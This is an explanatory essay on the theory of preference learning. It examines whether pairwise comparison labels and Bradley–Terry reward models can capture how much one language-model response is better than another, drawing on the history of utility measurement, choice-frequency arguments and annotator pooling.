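Someone who distrusts gambles can ask about differences directly, such as whether the gap between the worst response and the middle one is bigger than the gap between the middle one and the best. The answers order *pairs* of responses by the size of the gap between them.

Baccelli and Mongin trace the history of this idea. In 1909 the economist Vilfredo Pareto remarked that a consumer can tell which of two changes satisfies him more, but he set the remark aside as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange returned to it in 1934 and claimed that such comparisons would yield cardinal utility, but his proof was faulty. The mathematician Franz Alt gave a sound proof in 1936. In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955), Suppes and Winet, apparently unaware of Alt's work, gave axioms for utility differences and aimed for the precision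 of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their axioms measured only the absolute size of a change, not whether it was a gain or a loss. Suppes and others later published a version with signs.

We can measure how much better one response is than another by finding responses that improve from the worse to the better in steps a person judges equal, then counting the steps. If three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 100, and the unit is the step from the worst to the middle one, it takes 99 more steps to reach the best.

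Determining the spacing between responses takes far more than three of them. With only three, comparing the two steps between them can show that the upper step is larger than the lower one, but not whether it is twice or 99 times as large. The theorems that determine spacing therefore assume a set of options rich enough to always include a response that makes two steps exactly equal. A real set of responses gives only inequalities, which limit the possible spacings without determining the exact one. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose ResponseRank method learns from comparisons ranked by strength, say that such rankings identify utility up to a linear transformation "under reasonable assumptions".

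Order alone can sometimes show which of two differences is larger. If a is better than b and b is better than c, the step from c to a must be larger than the step from c to b. *Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) works out how far this goes. With four responses a, b, c and d, we can compare a's lead over b with c's lead over d. In 12 of the 24 possible rankings, one lead is positive and the other negative, so the answer is obvious. In the other 12, both leads have the same sign, and order determines which is larger only in the 4 where one gap lies inside the other. The remaining 8 rankings, a third of the total, leave the answer open.

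Comparison labels rank responses only against others to the same prompt, so they can't show that a gap on one prompt contains a gap on another. The rankings therefore can't determine whether correcting a medical error is a bigger improvement than smoothing a sentence in a response to a different prompt. A person can easily judge this, and her answer provides evidence about importance that no question about a single prompt can provide.

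### Choosing which prompts to fix

Suppes and Winet wanted to compare differences in value using people's choices rather than their introspection. In one of their examples, a housewife owns a toaster and a waxer. She can trade the toaster for a waffle iron, or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she trades the toaster, the change from toaster to waffle iron is worth at least as much to her as the change from waxer to blender.

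Choosing between Model 1 and Model 2 is the same as choosing which of a model's two bad responses to fix when a developer can fix only one. Ana would fix the response to prompt 1, for a gain of 3 instead of 1, and Ben would fix the response to prompt 2. One binary answer from each is therefore enough to tell them apart, which no number of comparison labels could do.

Comparing larger bundles of fixes measures the ratio. Suppose there are several more prompts like prompt 2, each with a fix that Ana values at 1. If she would rather fix prompt 1 than two of these, but would rather fix four of these than prompt 1, her ratio is between 2 and 4. This becomes unwieldy in the medical example, where she would have to consider about 500 style fixes at once. Using probabilities reduces that number. A model that corrects the medical error in only 1% of its responses gains 0.01 × 100 = 1, as much as a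 model that makes five style fixes worth 0.2 each. A developer who is indifferent between these two models has revealed a ratio of 500 to 1 by considering six prompts.

In principle, choices between whole models identify everything in the formula for U(π). But Whitfill and Slocum say that a labeler might need weeks to decide whether she prefers GPT-4o or Grok 3. One of their experiments used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so that people could look at every difference before choosing.

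The table lists what each question would identify if people answered it without error as many times as needed.

| What the person compares | Order on a prompt | Spacing on a prompt | Importance of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses to one prompt | Yes | No | No |
| All responses to one prompt, as a ranking | Yes | No | No |
| Lotteries over responses to one prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Improvements on one prompt | Yes | Yes, given enough responses | No |
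| Improvements on different prompts | Yes | Yes, given enough responses | Yes, given enough responses |
| Models that differ on several prompts, including mixtures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every row except the ranking can consist entirely of binary answers. Comparison labels are therefore limited because people compare two responses to the same prompt, not because each answer is binary. An annotation interface with two buttons can measure spacing and importance if people use it to choose between lotteries or bundles.

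A developer can also combine different kinds of questions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two kinds of data determines something the other doesn't, the two together always leave less ambiguity than either alone. Lotteries on single prompts could determine the spacing between responses to each prompt. To find the relative importance of the prompts, the developer could then compare an improvement on each one with an improvement on a common reference prompt. A set of 1,000 prompts would need 999 of these comparisons, each repeated at different odds until the developer finds the ratio. That is too much work to do by hand for a whole training set, but a developer could do it for a few dozen kinds of prompts.

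### Does strength mean anything beyond choice?

The discussion so far assumes that strength of preference is a real quantity that could be measured, which many economists have doubted. Early in the twentieth century, economists found they could explain what consumers buy from the order of their preferences alone, and most came to regard utility numbers as a convenient way to record that order.

Baccelli and Mongin divide this doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims: that utilities only represent preferences, that preferences only rank options, and that choices only reveal the ranking. Someone can accept some of these and reject others. Writing about Lange's proposal in 1935, the economist R. G. D. Allen accepted that a person might compare the intensities of her preferences, but held that this "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". He thought we could learn about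 these intensities only by introspection or by asking other people about theirs. As Baccelli and Mongin read him, Suppes accepted that utilities only represent preferences, but thought that preferences have strength and that suitable choices reveal it.

Choices between lotteries are enough to yield cardinal utilities, but these support Suppes less than they seem to, because they can reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how good she thinks each response is. Suppose she is indifferent between getting the middle of three responses for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst. She may think the middle response is nearly as good as the best, or she may think it is exactly halfway between the worst and the best and dislike gambling. In both cases, its utility is 0.9 on a scale where the worst response is 0 and the best is 1.

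Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't by itself show that differences in lottery utility measure strength of preference, because none of its axioms is about strength of preference. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made this objection in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin endorse it. Daniel Ellsberg had already distinguished the two ideas in the title of a 1954 article, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'". Linking them requires further assumptions. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for lottery utility to coincide with a measure of preference differences, but we would still need a reason to think that people satisfy such conditions.

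Baccelli and Mongin think Suppes's argument is stronger for swaps that involve no risk, such as the toaster and the waxer. The housewife makes a real choice, and it is plainly about which improvement is larger. An ordinalist could object that some of these choices are artificial, because if both trades would leave her worse off, she would refuse both unless the experimenter forced her to choose. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experiments on choice always put people in artificial situations, and that forced losses are unnecessary anyway. If going from x to w is a bigger improvement than going from z to y, then going back from w to x is a bigger loss than going back from y to z, so the experimenter can compare losses by looking at choices among improvements. They cautiously defend Suppes's idea.

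Even these choices do not determine a single utility scale. Suppose a person judges the step from worst to middle to be exactly as large as the step from middle to best. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 fit her answer if she compares differences, and utilities of 1, 2 and 4 fit it if she compares ratios. Baccelli and Mongin argue more generally that utilities are cardinal only relative to a format, which someone has to choose. The choice matters when a developer averages utilities. On the first scale, an even chance of the best or the worst response has an average utility of 1, the same as the middle response. On the second, it has an average utility of 2.5, compared with 2 for the middle response.

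The economist David Friedman favours cardinal utility, but he writes in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* that which approach is better in general remains an open question. A developer doesn't have to wait for the answer, because she needs numbers that predict which models she would choose, and Whitfill and Slocum's theorems define r by those choices. Suppose she rejects a policy that usually gives excellent answers but gives a dangerous one 1% of the time. Her decision is the same whether she rejects it because the dangerous answer is so bad or because she dislikes the gamble. The policy is a lottery over responses, so lottery utility is the right measure.

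The dispute matters in practice when a developer asks people to rate how much better one response is. People rate by introspection, and their ratings may not equal the r that their choices between models would reveal. An annotator might call two improvements equally large and still refuse to trade one for the other at equal odds. A developer who trains on ratings assumes that the ratings and choices roughly agree, and she can test this by asking some of the same people to choose between bundles.

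### How far the impossibility result reaches

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can find the preferred model from comparison labels alone for every possible developer and every possible set of models. Their theorem doesn't establish how often an algorithm will fail, or how badly. If one available model is best on every prompt, labels are enough to find it.

Their experiment with pairs of models gives some idea of what happens in milder conditions. The labelers also gave ordinary feedback on each of the three prompts. In 83% of 401 cases, DPO, using only the order of the responses, favoured the model the labeler preferred. Some of these cases may have been easy because one model was better on all three prompts. The other 17% may include ordinary labeling mistakes and cases where order was not enough to identify the preferred model. So the figure is only a rough guide to how often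 missing magnitudes cause the wrong choice. Three prompts are also few compared with a training set.

The worst case depends on what the developer already knows. Suppose she is confident that no improvement in her data is worth more than three times any other. A model that wins a share w of the prompts then gains at least w and loses at most 3(1 − w), in units of the smallest improvement, so it must be better overall if w is above 75%. If improvements can differ by a factor of 500, as in the medical example, it has to win more than 99.8% of prompts before its win rate alone guarantees that it is better. A developer can therefore base a decision on labels when one model wins by a wide margin and the improvements are fairly similar in size, and she can often judge both without measuring preference strength precisely.

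The theorem also concerns a single person's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum prefer to treat that person as the developer, and they assume that the labels reflect the developer's preferences on every prompt. In practice, the labels come from annotators who may disagree with the developer and with each other.

Independence is the most questionable of the four conditions on preferences. Together with the others, it implies that the value of fixing the answer to one prompt doesn't depend on how the model handles the rest. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to two prompts, and its developer can't release it until both are fixed. Fixing only one is worth 1 to her, because she still can't release the model, but fixing both is worth 10. No reward function r(x, y) can represent this, because if each fix is worth 1, the two together must be worth 2.

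Comparison labels are still not enough if some developers' preferences violate independence. Ana and Ben both satisfy it, so no algorithm that uses only these labels can serve them both, whatever other developers prefer. Allowing more kinds of preferences only adds people whom the algorithm has to serve. Without independence, scoring single responses also fails as a remedy. If the value of a fix depends on the other prompts, no set of these scores is enough, however accurate, and the developer has to evaluate whole models.

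Continuity fails for a developer who would not accept any risk of a dangerous answer for any improvement in style. Suppose A is safe and well written, B is safe and clumsy, and C is dangerous. She prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some random mixture of A and C to be as good as B, but she considers every such mixture worse than B because it sometimes gives the dangerous answer. No finite reward for the safe answer captures this preference. She needs a rule that puts safety first, and comparison labels don't contain that rule either.

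## Reading strength from how often people choose

The proof about Ana and Ben assumes that they pick the better response every time. Real annotators are less consistent, especially when two responses are close in quality. The main reply to the impossibility result relies on this inconsistency. If people's choices vary often when the difference is small and rarely when it is large, how often they choose a response shows how much better they think it is.

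The Bradley–Terry model turns this idea into numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben label the two prompts many times, with a choice consistency β of 1. Ana values the better response at 3 on prompt 1 and at 1 on prompt 2, so she picks it 95% of the time on prompt 1 and 73% of the time on prompt 2. Ben's percentages are the reverse. Their datasets differ, so an algorithm can give each of them the right model. The proof still holds for labels that record only order, but under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a large set of labels also contains information about strength of preference.

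### From Thurstone to Luce

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that an observer has an inner reaction to each specimen, and that this reaction, which he called the "discriminal process", varies from one occasion to the next. When the observer compares two specimens, she picks the one that gets the stronger reaction on that occasion. The worse specimen therefore sometimes wins, and it wins more often the closer the two are in quality.

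Suppose the reactions to specimens A and B are independent and normally distributed, with averages a and b and standard deviations s_A and s_B. The observer then picks B with probability

$$P(B \succ A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-a}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The frequency depends on the distance between the specimens divided by the spread of the reactions.

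Bradley and Terry used a simpler formula in 1952. They gave each option a positive strength v and set the probability that option i beats option j to v_i/(v_i + v_j). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows that writing each strength as e^r, where r is the option's reward, turns this fraction into σ(r_i − r_j), the formula that developers use. An option with three times the strength of another beats it three times out of four, and its reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

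In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same formula by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. He assumed nothing about inner reactions. The formula also follows from Thurstone's account if a different distribution is used. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by treating the difference in quality between two responses as random, with a logistic distribution centred on the difference in their scores.

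### Turning frequencies into gaps

If a person picks the better response with probability p, solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in utility gives

$$\beta\,\big(u(y^+)-u(y^-)\big) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With β at 1, a response that wins 73% of the time is ahead by 1, and a response that wins 95% of the time is ahead by 2.9. These gaps depend on the distribution of the noise. The table compares the logistic distribution with Thurstone's normal one, scaled so that a 73% win rate means a gap of 1.

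| Better response wins | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The two nearly agree for win rates up to 95% and diverge above that. Choice data can rarely show which is right at very high win rates, because people so seldom choose the worse response there.

If the distribution is the same for every pair, a higher frequency always means a larger gap, even across prompts. A developer can therefore rank the gaps by size without knowing the distribution. With enough responses, such a ranking determines the relative sizes of the gaps, just as a ranking from direct comparisons of improvements does.

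She also needs many labels for each pair. With 100 independent labels and a true frequency of 95%, the estimated gap of 2.9 has a standard error of about 0.46. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gap takes about 240 labels at 95% and about 2,100 at 99.9%. One annotator can't easily supply these, since she would remember her earlier answers. A large group can, but the frequency then also reflects disagreement between people.

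### How careless judgements make a prompt look unimportant

Choice frequencies determine only the product of β and the difference in utility. If β differs from prompt to prompt, the impossibility result fully applies again. Ben values the better response at 1 on prompt 1 and at 3 on prompt 2. Suppose he judges prompt 1 very consistently, with a β of 3, and prompt 2 carelessly, with a β of 1/3. The products are 3 × 1 = 3 and 1/3 × 3 = 1, so he picks the better response 95% of the time on prompt 1 and 73% on prompt 2, the same frequencies as Ana. The two developers prefer different models, but even unlimited labels could not distinguish Ben from Ana.

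In practice, β could easily vary in a harmful way. An annotator without medical training may struggle to tell which of two answers about drug interactions is correct, but easily pick the warmer of two thank-you notes.

| Prompt | True gap | β | Better response wins | Gap inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 3 | 0.2 | 65% | 0.6 |
| Thank-you note | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 1.0 |

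The drug question matters six times as much as the note, but a developer who assumes the same β everywhere would conclude that it matters less, and more labels would only make her more confident in that wrong conclusion.

If β is the same for all pairs on one prompt, it cancels out of the ratio between any two gaps. Frequencies can then show spacing within the prompt, but still not the prompt's importance. Thurstone saw that even this weaker condition could fail. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, he considers three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. Reactions to B are one and a half times as variable as reactions to A, and reactions to C are one and a half times as variable as reactions to B. The step from B to C is one and a half times as large as the step from A to B, yet observers notice each step 71% of the time.

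Psychologists of the time distinguished Weber's law, about which physical differences people notice, from Fechner's law, about how strong a sensation is. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that one set of data can test both only if the spread of reactions is the same for every stimulus. He was still trying to estimate a separate spread for each stimulus in 1932, when he called the problem "rather troublesome" in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*.

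Separating β from utility requires information that these choices don't contain. The choices between bundles of improvements described earlier would provide it, but a developer who has those can infer importance from them directly and has little need for the frequencies.

### Differences that nobody misses

Choice frequencies also can't measure large differences well, because they can't rise above 100%. Whitfill and Slocum compare two cases. In the first, two responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

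Win rates near 100% are very hard to measure, though under the model they cover a wide range of strengths. A response that wins 99% of the time is ahead by 4.6, and one that wins 99.99% of the time is ahead by 9.2. In the earlier medical example, correcting the dangerous error was worth 100 and improving the style was worth 0.2. With β at 1, the response with better style would win 55% of the time, and the dangerous answer would win once in about 10⁴³ comparisons.

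Annotators also make slips unrelated to the responses, such as clicking the wrong button. If slips reverse 1% of answers, even the medical correction wins only 99% of the time. The inferred gap then can't exceed 4.6, which is 23 times the style gap, although the true ratio is 500. Choice frequency measures how easily people can tell which response is better. The typo therefore also gets a gap of 4.6 because anyone can see it, even though it hardly matters.

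When the better response wins every time, the inferred gap has no upper limit. Each label adds 0.0067 to the loss at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The mathematician L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that no finite scores fit best if the options can be divided into two groups where one group wins every comparison with the other. This condition always holds for a prompt with two responses and a single label.

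*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects the trained policy. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of two responses by e^{gap/λ}, so an infinite gap reduces the losing response's probability to zero however large the KL penalty λ is. The penalty therefore stops working where the labels are unanimous, which can happen by chance in a small sample. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, five independent labels all favour it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

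According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less affected by this than DPO in practice, because developers regularize the reward model and it never fits the labels perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. Their method replaces the log-odds in the objective with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. This keeps the KL penalty effective, but the objective can no longer represent large magnitudes, so a typo and a dangerous error count the same if both lose every time.

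Other researchers keep the log-odds and penalize large scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to perfectly ordered comparisons, so it subtracts the sum of squared scores divided by 2C from the log-likelihood. With two responses and one label, the same label gives a score gap of about 0.7 when C is 1 and about 3.9 when C is 100. The paper uses C = 1 because performance fell at lower values and levelled off at higher ones. This is a sensible way to choose a setting, but it doesn't measure how strongly the annotator prefers one response.

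### Learning from one label per pair

As Whitfill and Slocum note, real datasets typically contain a single label for each pair, so nobody can observe how often people would choose each response. The best defence of standard practice, set out by Kaufmann and colleagues in an appendix to *ResponseRank*, is that a reward model learns from all the pairs together, although their own method is meant to improve on standard practice. A neural network gives similar scores to similar responses, so labels on many similar pairs can stand in for repeated labels on one pair. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a response that cites a source and one that doesn't, and annotators prefer the citation in 800. If the citation is the only difference the network can detect, it learns a score gap of log 4, or about 1.4, even though each pair has only one label.

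This works if the pairs are alike. If people prefer the citation 99% of the time on half the prompts and 61% of the time on the other half, the average is 80%. The correct gaps are 4.6 and about 0.4, but a network that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt learns 1.4 for both.

Generalization can also provide magnitudes, even when people choose consistently. Suppose a response's utility is a weighted sum of its faults. If people would accept four extra typos to avoid one factual error but wouldn't accept six, a factual error weighs between four and six times as much as a typo. The order of people's preferences is enough to put bounds on this ratio, and if the weights are the same for every prompt, the ratio is too. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because it allows a person to value responses to different prompts in unrelated ways.

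An experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues suggests that models learn much of what they know about size through this second route. They generated items with 20 random features, assigned them utilities with a random neural network, and trained a small Bradley–Terry model on 50 comparisons. They then measured the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences in utility, where 0 means that the model learned nothing about size and 1 means that it learned the relative sizes perfectly. Over 100 runs, the average correlation was 0.53 both when simulated people chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, getting about 8% of the labels wrong, and when they never made a mistake. Error-free choices contain no information about frequency, so the model must have inferred the sizes in the second case from order and from its bias toward smooth functions.

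Kaufmann and colleagues also argue in the appendix that RLHF would probably not have worked as well as it has if reward models learned sizes arbitrarily. That seems right, but the sizes could be better than arbitrary and still be inaccurate. They describe strength learned this way as indirect and possibly weak, noisy and dependent on the model's assumptions. Their simulated items also all came from one distribution, and the model could compare any item with any other, whereas comparison labels for language models only compare responses to the same prompt.

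They add that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the labels give no basis for comparing the utility of a poem with that of a piece of code. This doesn't matter for policy training, because adding a different constant to the utilities for each prompt doesn't change which model is best. The relative size of utility gaps does matter, and comparing gaps across the two domains requires either that β be the same in both or that the network's weights carry over correctly. A network that gives factual errors the same weight everywhere would treat a wrong drug dose like a wrong quiz answer. If the network can learn a different weight for each prompt, the labels again don't determine the prompts' relative importance.

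### What the fitted scores recover

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that true scores exist and asked whether the data reveal them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. For any two responses that a dataset compares, they consider how often each one wins. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model can represent these frequencies exactly when there is a positive function h for which

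$$\frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{P(y' \succ y \mid x)} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every compared pair. The logarithm of h is then the score.

A developer can check the consequences of this condition. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each score gap is 1, so A must lead C by 2 and beat it 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, no scores fit all three frequencies.

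Even when no scores fit the frequencies exactly, training still produces some. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true frequencies, measuring closeness by KL divergence and weighting each pair by how often the dataset compares it. The scores therefore depend on how often the developer asks about each pair, even if people's preferences stay the same. If she compares the three pairs above equally often, the fitted gap between A and C is about 1.4. The gap falls to about 1.05 if she compares A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, and rises to about 1.9 if she compares A with C a tenth as often.

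More data doesn't remove this kind of error. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues started with choice frequencies that a Bradley–Terry model could represent, then altered them so that none could, without changing which Bradley–Terry model came closest. With 131,072 samples, the fitted scores were close to that model's scores for both sets of data. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered data, compared with 2.8 for the original.

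Scores can also reflect sampling when the model fits perfectly. Suppose a dataset draws the winner and the loser of each pair independently for a given prompt, from distributions p₊ and p₋. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

Developers create such data when they take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. On a medical prompt, the strong model might give the correct dose 90% of the time and the weak model 45% of the time. The score gap between a correct and an incorrect dose is then log(0.90/0.45) − log(0.10/0.55), or about 2.4. On another prompt, the strong model might open with a certain greeting 40% of the time and the weak model 2% of the time. The same calculation gives a gap of about 3.5 between responses with and without the greeting. The reward model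 would score the greeting as the bigger improvement because it is better evidence of which model wrote the response. *RLVF* (2024) derives the same kind of score for the artificial preference pairs it uses to train a model on verbal feedback.

When people actually judge the pairs, showing a pair more often adds wins to both responses in proportion, so the odds between them stay the same. If the Bradley–Terry model can represent people's choices, how often each pair appears affects only how precisely the developer can estimate the gaps between responses.

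A developer can also use the score formula in reverse, making training learn any chosen score r by drawing winners with probabilities equal to the losers' probabilities multiplied by e^r. Pukdee and colleagues used this method to compare an artificial score with a version that ranked responses in the same order but spaced them evenly. With few samples, training on the evenly spaced version ranked responses considerably more accurately. A developer who designs artificial pairs to make the ranking easy to learn may therefore end up choosing the gaps between scores herself, and evenly spaced gaps would not show how much worse a dangerous error is than a small one.

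They also warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for data in which someone wrote the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then far from independent. Corrections of dangerous errors will often be such edits. Independence is hard to test with real text, so a developer may have to judge it from how she collected the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a more modest view of the model. It recommends reading Bradley–Terry as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", not as a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

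### Testing the evidence against Bradley–Terry

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry assumption also fails in real data. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, they asked labelers how much money it was worth to them to get the better response instead of the worse one.

They first write that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of stated values across pairs, whereas the actual distribution is more peaked and has thinner tails. But the logistic distribution in the model describes noise in judging a single pair, as the model's derivation from random differences shows. The model implies nothing about how true gaps vary from one pair to another. If every pair in a dataset had a true gap of exactly 1, choices could still follow the model perfectly. A non-logistic spread across pairs is therefore compatible with the model.

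The second conclusion comes from comparing two models, one trained on the stated values and the other trained on ordinary comparison labels using DPO. For pairs held out of training, Whitfill and Slocum measured the mean squared error (MSE) between each model's reward differences and the stated values. They report that "the cardinal data's MSE is 55.92% smaller than the ordinal data's".

Squared error depends on units, and the rewards from DPO have no natural unit. If the stated values of three improvements are 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the model gets their relative sizes exactly right but has a mean squared error of 4.7. Before training, Whitfill and Slocum scaled the stated values to have the same standard deviation as the rewards from Bradley–Terry models. They don't report rescaling the ordinal model's predictions to fit the stated values before computing its error.

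Matching the standard deviations would still not make the comparison fair. Suppose both models' predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the stated values, which have mean 0 and variance 1. If the ordinal model's predictions have the same mean and variance, its mean squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to make smaller predictions when the values are hard to predict, which lowers its error to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. This is 35% lower, although neither model's predictions contain more information about relative sizes. If the ordinal model's predictions had a standard deviation of 1.37, the other model's error would be about 56% lower.

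A model trained on pure noise learns to predict differences close to zero, so its squared error is lower than that of a model whose predictions vary for no good reason. The two models could therefore have different errors even if the stated values contained only noise, contrary to what Whitfill and Slocum argue. The 55.92% figure may partly reflect real information about strength, but we can't tell from it how much. Correlation would be a fairer measure, as would squared error after multiplying the ordinal model's predictions by a single factor estimated on other pairs.

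Their argument about typos and medical errors doesn't depend on either result and is still the stronger objection. To test it directly, researchers would have many people compare the same pairs, convert the choice frequencies into gaps, and check whether the gaps are proportional to how much people say the improvements are worth. Whitfill and Slocum's training data can't be used for this test because only one labeler judged each pair.

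## Pooling people who care to different degrees

When many people compare the same pair of responses, the choice frequencies mix how strongly people prefer a response with how many of them prefer it. Even if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the same β, the pooled labels can favour the response with the lower average utility.

Take two responses, A and B, with β at 1. Suppose 75% of people prefer A by 1 and 25% prefer B by 4. Average utility favours B by 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. In comparisons, A's supporters pick A 73.1% of the time and B's supporters pick A 1.8% of the time, so A wins

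$$0.75 \times 0.731 + 0.25 \times 0.018 = 55.3\%.$$

A reward model fitted to these labels gives A a reward that is log(0.553/0.447), or 0.21, higher than B's. If everyone preferred A by 0.21, A would also win 55.3% of comparisons. Both cases produce the same win rate, but B has the higher average utility in the first and A in the second. Collecting more pooled labels therefore wouldn't show which response has the higher average utility. The earlier proof about Ana and Ben needed two prompts and error-free choices, whereas this example uses one prompt and noisy choices.

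### Where the strength gets lost

The loss occurs because σ flattens as preferences get stronger. Preferring B by 4 is four times as strong as preferring A by 1, but it moves a person's choice probability 48.2 points away from 50%, while preferring A by 1 moves it 23.1 points. Each of B's supporters therefore counts about twice as much as each of A's, when they should count four times as much. Even if they preferred B by 400 instead of 4, A would still win 54.8% of comparisons, because a person's probability of choosing B cannot exceed 100%.

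If choice probability rose linearly with the difference in utility, the win rate would follow average utility exactly. For example, in a voting model that Gölz and colleagues recall, each person votes for one option with a probability equal to its utility, so the vote count is an unbiased estimate of total utility. Halpern and colleagues note that under any nonlinear relationship, two populations can have the same win rate but different average utilities.

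How far σ departs from a straight line depends on β. The table keeps the same population and changes only how consistently people choose.

| β | A wins |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.4% |
| 0.5 | 49.7% |
| 1 | 55.3% |
| 5 | 74.5% |
| No errors | 75.0% |

B has the higher average utility in every row, but it wins only in the first two, where differences in utility fall on the nearly straight middle part of σ. As β rises, the result approaches a count of how many people prefer each response. Noisy choices therefore give more weight to people who care a lot, but they also require more data. With β at 0.1, a developer needs about 28,000 labels before B's lead is twice its standard error.

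### What the fitted scores rank

With three or more responses, pooled frequencies usually fit no Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of all people see no difference between A, B and C, and the other half prefer A to B by 3 and B to C by 3. Then A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two frequencies would require the third to be 88%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several.

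Training still produces scores, and an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit, in which each response can take any score, ranks responses by *Borda score*. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random response from those the developer draws for comparison. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century.

Halpern and colleagues give the proof for one prompt and unlimited data. Let D(y) be the probability of drawing response y for a comparison, and P(y ≻ z) the share of people's choices that favour y over z.

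1. Training minimizes the expected loss, −E[P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))], where y and z are independent draws from D.
2. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score r(y) is

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

3. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so for every response that the developer draws,

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

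4. The right-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every response, and it rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score.

The proof does not assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo found the equation in step 3 in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. The result also applies to DPO, which raises a response's probability relative to the starting policy more when the response has a higher Borda score.

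For a single Bradley–Terry chooser, Borda score and utility rank responses in the same order. For a mixed group, the two orders can differ, as they do in Shirali and colleagues' example about summaries, where three equal groups make up the population.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

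With β at 1, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest Borda score despite having the lowest average utility. This might be acceptable to a developer who wants few people to object, because Borda ranks broadly acceptable responses above polarizing ones. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. Borda measures how widely people accept a response, so a developer who wants average utility needs a different measure.

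Borda scores also depend on how often the developer samples each response. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, 5. If the third response makes up 2% of the draws and the other two appear equally often, the second response also has the highest Borda score. At 4%, the first response does, because comparisons with the third response are now more common and the first wins 57% of them, while the second wins 52%. Pooling people thus makes the ranking depend on sampling, as happens whenever no Bradley–Terry model fits.

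This problem is likely with language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Two paraphrases of the third response, each drawn 2% of the time, would change the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours, but someone still has to decide which responses count as near.

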